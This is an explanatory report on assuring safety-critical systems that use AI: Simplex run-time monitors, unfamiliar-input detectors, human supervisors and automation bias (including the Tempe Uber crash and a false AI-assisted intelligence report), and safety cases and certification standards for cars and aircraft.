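A run-time monitor lets engineers use an AI controller that they can't verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller runs the system in normal operation while a verified monitor checks for an imminent breach of the safety limits. If the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a verified backup. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft, requiring a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex software. Aviation authorities still have to certify the aircraft as a whole.

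Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its software runs ten cycles a second. The backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. One cycle goes like this:

1. The sensors measure the car's speed and its distance from the lorry.
2. The AI proposes a command, in this case to accelerate at 2 m/s².
3. The monitor calculates where that command would put the car at the end of the cycle: 2 metres closer, at 20.2 metres per second.
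4. It then calculates how much room the backup would need from there: 20.2 × 0.2 + 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 38 metres.
5. If the lorry is more than 40 metres away, the switch passes on the AI's command. Otherwise the backup takes over and brakes.

With the lorry 39 metres away, the monitor would reject the command. If the car braked immediately, it would stop in 37.3 metres, with 1.7 metres to spare. The monitor has to act while the backup can still work, which is often before a passenger would notice any danger.

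The safety proof does not depend on how the AI behaves. If the car can stop in time at the start of a cycle, and the switch passes on only commands that leave the car able to stop in time, then the car can also stop in time at the start of the next cycle. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the car would not hit the lorry even if the AI proposed random commands.

The proof depends on its assumptions. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 m/s², and the car would need 104 metres to stop. If the distance measurement could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to treat the lorry as 2 metres closer than measured. Each extra allowance makes the car safer but also makes the monitor interrupt more often. A monitor that allowed for every oncoming driver to swerve at any moment would never let the car drive.

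Some variations on this design adjust the AI's command gradually instead of switching to a backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance, because the system can check the backup's plans as it runs. The system keeps the last plan that passed and uses it if the next one fails. In simulations, this provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 fighters, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

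Real F-16s already carry a monitor of this kind, Auto GCAS, for human pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the plane upright and pulls up. The backup is one fixed manoeuvre, which is much easier to analyse than everything a pilot might do.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, is the most prominent example of AI flying an aircraft under this kind of supervision. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In the programme's early simulated dogfights, AI agents won all five rounds against human pilots. But their developers hadn't yet trained them to follow safety rules, including limits that stop a pilot from damaging the aircraft, according to Defense News (2024). The agents had learned by flying billions of simulated fights, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

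AI agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. DARPA (2023) described tests of software from four developers, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. After 21 flights, the team moved on to dogfights with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme (DefenseScoop, 2024), and sometimes revised the flight software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page.

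The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, and Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says they never had to do so during the dogfights. Breaking Defense reports that the AI never violated the norms for safe flight. These results are encouraging, but two weeks of dogfights provide little evidence about rare failures. The published accounts also mention fail-safes without explaining what they were or how often they were triggered.

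A safety pilot is also a limited backup. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they were just over a second apart at 2,000 feet. That is hardly enough time for a person to notice a bad command and correct it, so protection in the closest passes had to come mainly from the software and the rules of the exercise.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitor in the car example checks commands. A monitor can also check inputs and hand control to a backup when an image looks too different from the training data. Some detectors use the network's confidence in its answer. Others use the numbers computed in the network's inner layers to measure how far the image is from the training examples. Both methods produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which an image counts as unfamiliar.

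Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. Researchers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. On difficult image tests, where the unfamiliar objects resemble the familiar ones, detectors have often accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

Even a much better detector would struggle in a car. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The camera takes ten images a second, and one in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar:

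36,000 images per hour × 5% = about 1,800 false alarms per hour

36,000 images per hour × 1/10,000 × 90% = about 3 correct alarms per hour

A car that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be usable. Developers can program it to stop only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would cut false stops to about four or five an hour. But false alarms cluster in neighbouring images, as other errors do, so the actual rate would be higher.

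Detectors are also limited because they measure how unfamiliar an input is, rather than whether the car is handling it correctly. A car may respond well to an unfamiliar carnival float by stopping behind it, yet misread an ordinary street. An alarm is therefore more useful as a reason to slow down, or to save the recording for the next round of training, than as the only trigger for an emergency stop.

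### Stopping safely

When an automated driving system can't continue safely, it has to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition (or mitigated risk condition). Cars have an advantage over aircraft, because an aircraft's backup has to keep flying until it can land. But stopping isn't always safe. A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that halts at a junction may block an ambulance. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually better, but it means changing lanes, perhaps with the same faulty sensors that caused the problem.

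Backup manoeuvres can cause harm, as in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but it was wrong here because the software had misjudged the type of collision. A monitor that checked only whether the road ahead was clear would have allowed the manoeuvre.

### When the monitor shares the AI's sensors

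The monitor in the lorry example works only if it receives an accurate distance to the lorry. If that measurement comes from the same camera and network that guide the AI, and the network mistakes the overturned lorry for open road, the monitor will approve the acceleration. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the distance measurement is accurate is false.

Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor on its own misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures were independent, a dangerous command would get through once in a million hours. Now suppose a tenth of the AI's dangerous commands come from sensing errors that mislead the monitor as well. The rate becomes

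1/1,000 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/1,000) = about 1 in 10,000 hours

This is a hundred times worse than the figure that assumes independent failures. Ice covering both a camera and a radar is an example of such a common-cause failure. Improving the monitor's logic would barely help.

The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor and a simpler way of interpreting its data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on work that includes Perception Simplex, a design meant to keep collision avoidance verifiable even when the main obstacle detector fails. Perception Simplex uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that looks for solid objects in the car's path. Engineers can write down and check a geometric statement such as "something solid is 30 metres ahead", so the algorithm doesn't need to recognize a pedestrian.

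A geometric monitor avoids the problem of the missing definition of a pedestrian, but only for collisions with things that lidar can detect. Heavy rain or spray can hide objects from lidar, and a cloud of exhaust can look solid and make the car brake unnecessarily. The monitor also can't predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road, so the car still depends on the learned component to slow down early.

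## People as a safety check on AI

When a run-time monitor can't tell that an AI system is wrong, developers often rely on a person to notice. Test drivers in experimental cars and officers who review computer-generated missile warnings both have this job. But a supervisor makes the system safer only by catching its errors, and people miss many of them.

### Calculating what a supervisor adds

The chance that an error gets past both the machine and the person is

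undetected error = P(AI wrong) × P(person misses it, given that AI is wrong)

If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the person misses one error in 100, the result is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

If the person accepts half of the AI's wrong outputs, the combined error rate rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000, even though the AI is just as accurate.

A person's value as a safety check depends heavily on how often they are right when the AI is wrong. Someone who judges 99% of all radar tracks correctly may still miss most of the AI's errors, because a blurred track that the software misjudges may be hard for a person to judge too.

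People can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose the person in the first example catches 99% of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects 1% of its correct outputs. About one decision in 100 would then be wrong, ten times as many as if the AI had worked alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias", and the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine "algorithm aversion".

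### Experiments with military personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

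On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. The formula uses the rate among only the trials where the AI was wrong, which Kahn and colleagues estimate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. At those rates, if an AI erred once in 1,000 outputs, cadets would let through about one error in 12,000 outputs and the public about one in 5,500.

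Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though, the difference remained. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could work, though the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

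The cadets failed to switch to correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the public. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, but the figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of easy AI trials that 236 cadets would have had altogether, so it probably includes many in which the cadet already had the right answer.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. That description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a system with an undeserved reputation could probably mislead them.

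Israeli researchers found more distrust of AI. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if it would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), but urges caution because this is a single study.

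Willingness to approve strikes is also different from skill at spotting bad ones. An earlier experiment described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* found that explanations made people accept AI recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Explanations that reduce distrust may therefore leave more errors undetected.

In Australia, 81 officer cadets each watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of the labels were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect, and participants knew from the briefing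 that labels might be wrong. They could also see for themselves whether the person held a gun or a phone, whereas an officer in a missile-warning centre can't see the missile.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction meant extra work. Those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

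All of these results may be too optimistic for a mature system. At West Point the advice was wrong so often that cadets had reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Suppose developers reduce an AI's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but users' miss rate rises from 10% to 50% because they rarely see a mistake. The tenfold improvement in the AI then only halves undetected errors, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

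### How quickly drivers can take over

A driver supervising a car has to notice a problem and act in time. Takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver starts driving, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats it as the minimum warning a driver must get. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the average reaction time at about 2.72 seconds, based on earlier research, and a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres in that time. The same study tested two real cars in situations they couldn't handle, and the cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane.

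A time limit based on the average takeover time would be too short for many slower drivers. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Researchers still disagree about how much warning is enough. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* notes that some earlier studies allowed five or six seconds and others seven or eight, and uses seven.

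Drivers also differ in ways that an ordinary driving test doesn't measure. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main predictor of whether a driver took over without a collision, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a human operator supervising it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car and the operator did.

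| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicts her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard, because its design leaves this to the operator | Still looking down |
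| About 1 | Continues towards Herzberg | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Hits her at 39 mph | Has just begun to steer |

The system relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but when it recognized this one, she had less than half the average takeover time left to react. She could have prevented the crash only by watching the road earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

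It also blamed Uber for relying on the operator as a safeguard without doing enough to keep her attentive. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, then removed the second. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made Volvo's systems available again.

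### Rules on driver attention

Since July 2026, EU law has required all new cars to detect some of this inattention. At 50 km/h or more, they must warn drivers who look down for longer than 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover reaction time. Warnings earlier in the trip might have helped more, because the operator had looked away repeatedly.

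Drivers of Level 3 cars, who may stop watching the road, get more time to take over. UN Regulation 157 normally allows them at least ten seconds before the car starts a manoeuvre to stop itself.

The newer UN Regulation 185 requires a user to be "suitably engaged" before the system hands over control. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a more precise definition for a UN working-group session on 6–9 October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. The user's gaze could move between several areas relevant to driving, which makes sense because a driver about to take over should check the mirrors as well as the road.

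Related proposals from the same group would change the handover itself. The car would suspend any films or games, then gradually reduce its control as the user took over. It could increase its control again if the driving became unsafe. If the user was still not suitably engaged when time ran out, the car would have to stop safely.

These proposals are not yet law. Their most useful addition is requiring a response, because a camera can show that someone is facing the road but not that they understand what is happening on it.

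### A false intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report written with AI. According to the report, which circulated across the military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

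Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article at length. Military planes were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at an intelligence report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's unnamed sources said the report had "almost started a war".

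The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, but CNN credits the officials who examined the analyst's work. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that the public also doesn't know how the analyst used the chatbot or what exposed the mistake. Keating still considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but an analyst can also pass on a false claim because of a deadline or poor training.

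Human checking eventually stopped the operation. But the analyst had already missed the error, and the military had acted on the report before anyone examined its source. Having more people read a report adds little protection if they all rely on the same misidentification of the cargo. The officials also had time to investigate while the ship was at sea, but a commander facing a missile warning might not.

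### The case for human judgement and its limits

Supporters of human control argue that people bring context and doubt that a machine lacks. Keating cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computerized warning of American missiles to be false. A person may know that an attack makes no political sense, or that a sensor has been unreliable all week, even if nobody has given the software that information.

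People can also make things worse by doubting a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

Critics of relying on human control also point to fatigue, deference and lack of time. AI can worsen the lack of time by producing more for people to check. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks.

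Evidence from actual wars is disputed. Keating cites reporting that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If commanders order staff to accept doubtful outputs, training the staff to resist automation bias won't solve the problem.

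Both sides have good evidence, so human supervisors deserve credit only for the share of errors they would catch in their actual job. That share depends on how much time they have, whether they can consult an independent source, and whether they have the authority to stop the process.

### Testing people and AI together

Testing the AI alone gives only the first number in the formula. To get the second, testers have to show realistic errors to the people who will use the system, under their normal workload and at both the start and end of a shift. They should also compare the team's decisions with those of the person alone and the AI alone, since adding a person to the AI, or the AI to a person, could make the results worse.

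One useful method is to record a person's judgement before and after the AI gives its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often wrong AI output overturns a correct human judgement. This separates the harm done by the advice from mistakes that people would have made anyway. Testers also need cases in which the AI fails to raise an alarm. The West Point experiment could not measure those omissions, but the Tempe operator needed to notice a pedestrian whom the car had never correctly identified.

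Measuring a low miss rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that people miss fewer than one error in 100, testers need to see them catch about 300 errors without missing any. An AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs would make that many errors in about 300,000 outputs, which would take one person 3,000 working days to review at 100 a day.

Testers can speed up the test by planting errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. With one planted error in every 100 outputs, 100 reviewers could finish the test in three days. But they would see errors ten times as often as in real use, so they would probably be more alert. Each reviewer would also see only about three planted errors, far too few to identify someone who misses half of them, although the combined results would be enough to estimate the group's average.

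## Safety cases and technical standards for cars, aircraft and reactors

Test mileage, simulations, proofs and trials of human supervisors each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear operators were early users of the method. It spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and developers of driverless cars now use it.

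### A safety case for yielding at night

A safety case starts with a top claim. Engineers divide it into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keep dividing until they can support each sub-claim directly with evidence. They also write down the assumptions that connect the evidence to real use.

The safety case for a robotaxi that drives on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h might include the claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night". The engineers first have to make this claim precise. They decide that a pedestrian includes someone pushing a bicycle, that the claim applies both at crossings and away from them, and that the main driving software may fail to yield at most once in 500 encounters. This limit is loose because a separate lidar monitor, with its own safety case, has to catch most of these failures.

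| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away, missing fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 night-time test encounters without a miss | The test encounters resemble real ones |
| It gives way to pedestrians it has detected, failing fewer than 1 time in 1,000 | 100,000 simulated crossings with 60 failures | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
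| It can stop within 40 metres | Track tests from 50 km/h: 21 metres on a dry road, 31 on a wet one | The car does not drive on ice, and its brakes and tyres are in good order |

A failure to detect or a failure to give way would each break the top claim, so the engineers add the two limits:

1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/500

An assessor reviewing the apparently complete safety case finds that only 60 of the 3,000 test encounters involved people in dark clothes on a wet road. Because the car missed none of the 60, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 5% of such people. If they make up a tenth of the pedestrians the car will meet at night, this group alone could account for a miss in 1 encounter in 200, which is five times the limit for detection.

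The evidence in the table is still correct, but the test encounters may not resemble real ones. The developer could collect 600 clean encounters with people in dark clothes on wet roads, which would reduce the misses they could account for to 1 in 2,000 encounters. It could also keep the car off the road on rainy nights, or slow it to 30 km/h in the wet, where it needs only 13 metres to stop and so can detect people later and still stop in time.

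Small doubts also add up. Someone who is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims may be only 85% sure that all three are true.

### The main criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and discount contrary evidence. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

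The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006, not long after the manufacturer completed the safety case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it began by assuming the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and underestimated the danger of the kind of fire that destroyed the aircraft.

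Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. One is independent assessment, in which someone outside the development team looks for gaps, as the assessor did with the dark clothing. Its value depends on how thoroughly the assessor looks. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without properly checking it.

Another reply is to record counter-evidence in the safety case itself. Engineers list each reason a claim might be false, known as a defeater, and state what evidence would settle it. For example, "too few test pedestrians in dark clothes" would stay in the case as an open item until the developer dealt with it. This gives engineers a reason to look for problems, although they can list only the doubts someone has thought of.

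Developers can also attach safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false, to the claims. Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis detect all but 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 40 metres or more, and the fleet meets 5,000 pedestrians a night. If the claim is true, the fleet should log no more than about five late detections a night. Fifteen in one night would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt. But a car can't log a pedestrian it never detected, so the developer also needs a second sensor or a later review of the recordings to find the ones it missed.

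Indicators are probably the strongest reply because they come from real use and don't depend on the author's attitude, but they start working only once the car is on the road.

### What each car standard adds

Five documents cover different parts of the argument for a car with learned components.

| Document | Edition | What it covers | Question in the night-time example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards caused by faults | What if the camera or brake controller breaks? |
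| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault | What if a working camera misses dark clothing? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Does the training data include enough wet nights? |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Does the whole argument hold? |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First, 2024 | AI in safety functions in any industry | Should a learned component decide when to brake? |

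ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D, already requires a safety case. But it covers malfunctions in equipment and software, so it does not address failures like that of the Uber car in Tempe, which kept misclassifying Elaine Herzberg even though no part had broken. ISO is preparing a third edition of the standard.

ISO 21448 covers failures like the one in Tempe. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that turn a limitation of the system into a hazard. They change the design to make known hazardous scenarios safe, or exclude those scenarios from the ODD. Then they use varied tests and road driving to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The developer must set and justify a criterion for the remaining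 risk.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies both of these approaches to AI components. Engineers translate a safety requirement for the car into requirements for a network and its data, analyse how the network could violate those requirements, and build an argument that it meets them. They also plan how to monitor the network in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an interim document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

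UL 4600, from the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes, and requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators. The assessors may work for the developer if they are sufficiently independent of the project. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a test mileage, so two companies can follow it with very different arguments.

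The ISO/IEC report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A large pedestrian-detection network is probably class II at best. The report also grades how directly the AI affects safety, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on it. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. The joint ISO and IEC committee has been developing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them. This approach differs markedly from the 2010 edition of the general safety standard IEC 61508, which advised against using AI to correct faults at any integrity level except the lowest.

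None of the five documents specifies how often a network may miss a pedestrian. The developer proposes the acceptable rate, and the documents mainly govern how the developer must justify it. A United Nations working group is also drafting a reference document on AI risks in vehicles, which covers assurance arguments and the use of several sources of evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group planned to discuss on 14 December 2026 whether to add human oversight and controllability.

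### Tracing requirements to code in aircraft

Aviation standards are traditionally more prescriptive. Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard with five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions whose failure would not affect safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

Many of these objectives concern tracing between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a program must never recommend flying above the aircraft's maximum altitude. A developer turns this into a detailed requirement, such as "if the calculated altitude exceeds the limit, output the limit", and a programmer writes a few lines of code to meet it. Reviewers then check that every requirement has code and tests. They also check that every line of code traces back to a requirement, because code without one may do something nobody intended.

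The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that designers can't derive detailed requirements for a neural network from the higher-level requirements, because the network's weights take the place of the detailed ones. If a network calculates the altitude, programmers can still show that the software on the aircraft reproduces the weights exactly, but they can't show that the weights do what the aircraft needs.

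Code coverage doesn't fill the gap, because almost any input runs through the whole network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add that developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for much smaller ones on board, which can slightly change their behaviour. The FAA also sees a problem with failure analysis, because engineers may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviours in advance.

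### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a process called learning assurance to replace the missing links. Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA and an industry partner proposed in 2020 to add a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what an applicant has to do:

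1. Define the network's function, its operating conditions and the performance it must reach.
2. Set requirements for the data and check that the datasets meet them.
3. Train the network offline, keeping records that link each version to its data and settings.
4. Measure its performance on independent data, test how it responds to small disturbances, and put a limit on how much worse it could do on new inputs.
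5. Freeze the network, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Verify it as part of the complete system.

Applicants must also provide explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and record data for monitoring and accident investigations.

The limit in step 4 is called a generalization bound. For a frozen network and n independent test examples that represent real use, one simple version is

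true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where 1 − δ is the confidence. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. It falls to 0.12 points with a million examples.

These bounds are far too loose for aviation's stricter limits. A function whose failure would be "major" is allowed to fail about once in 100,000 flight hours. If a network produces one output a second and any wrong output could cause the failure, its error rate has to be below 1 in 360 million. Even if the network made no errors, developers would need more than a billion independent test examples to show that its error rate is that low. EASA has funded research into better ways of establishing the bounds, but for now much of the assurance has to come from monitors, pilots and other parts of the system.

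EASA therefore initially excludes learned components from items at levels A and B, and accepts only networks that developers train offline on labelled examples. Being a small part of a larger system does not lower a learned component's assurance level. EASA handles early applications individually, using special conditions.

The agency also classifies AI by its relationship with people. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels. Level 0 AI processes information without a link to decisions, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the severity levels A to E, so a Level 1 system could still need strict assurance if a pilot had no time to check its advice.

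EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes, they set general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people instead of amending each existing aviation rule. Comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not published its responses by September, and a second proposal for individual areas of aviation was still to come.

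In June 2026 the agency also published a draft of its next guidance paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules (EASA (2026)). It extends the guidance to operations with no person present, but this doesn't mean that EASA is ready to approve such operations.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Manufacturers need more detailed instructions than a regulator's guidance usually provides. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product is a standard for developing machine learning systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

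The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more trained models together with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Engineers develop and verify the constituent as a unit, after the usual safety assessment of the aircraft assigns it a level. Existing standards still govern the ordinary software and hardware, so the new process covers only the part where tracing fails.

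The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and that don't change in use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The edition stops at level C, so a manufacturer can't use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

Progress has been slow, and the standard is still a draft. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning due by mid-2027.

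Neither regulator is fully satisfied. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about the timetable, because it wants to use the standard in its own rules. The FAA objected that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and show that it meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
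- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The FAA has a good point, because regulators trust the DO-178C process partly for its record: software developed under it has flown for decades with few serious failures. Learning assurance has no such record. But measurements of the finished network can't show that it meets the strictest limits, so an applicant with a demanding function would need evidence from both learning assurance and measurement, and even that probably wouldn't be enough.

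### The FAA's position

The FAA has not proposed AI regulations like Europe's. Its roadmap favours using existing safety rules except where they prove inadequate, and learning from individual projects. Those rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating unacceptable hazards. The FAA expects them to be adequate for neural networks that don't change in use, but accepts that the existing methods for showing compliance are inadequate.

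The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. An applicant can assess a fixed network before it flies, and has to reassess each new version. A network that changes during flight has no single version to assess, so the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. It wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with drones and experimental aircraft.

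One of its first projects was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. The two agreed on a method for showing compliance, which the FAA approved.

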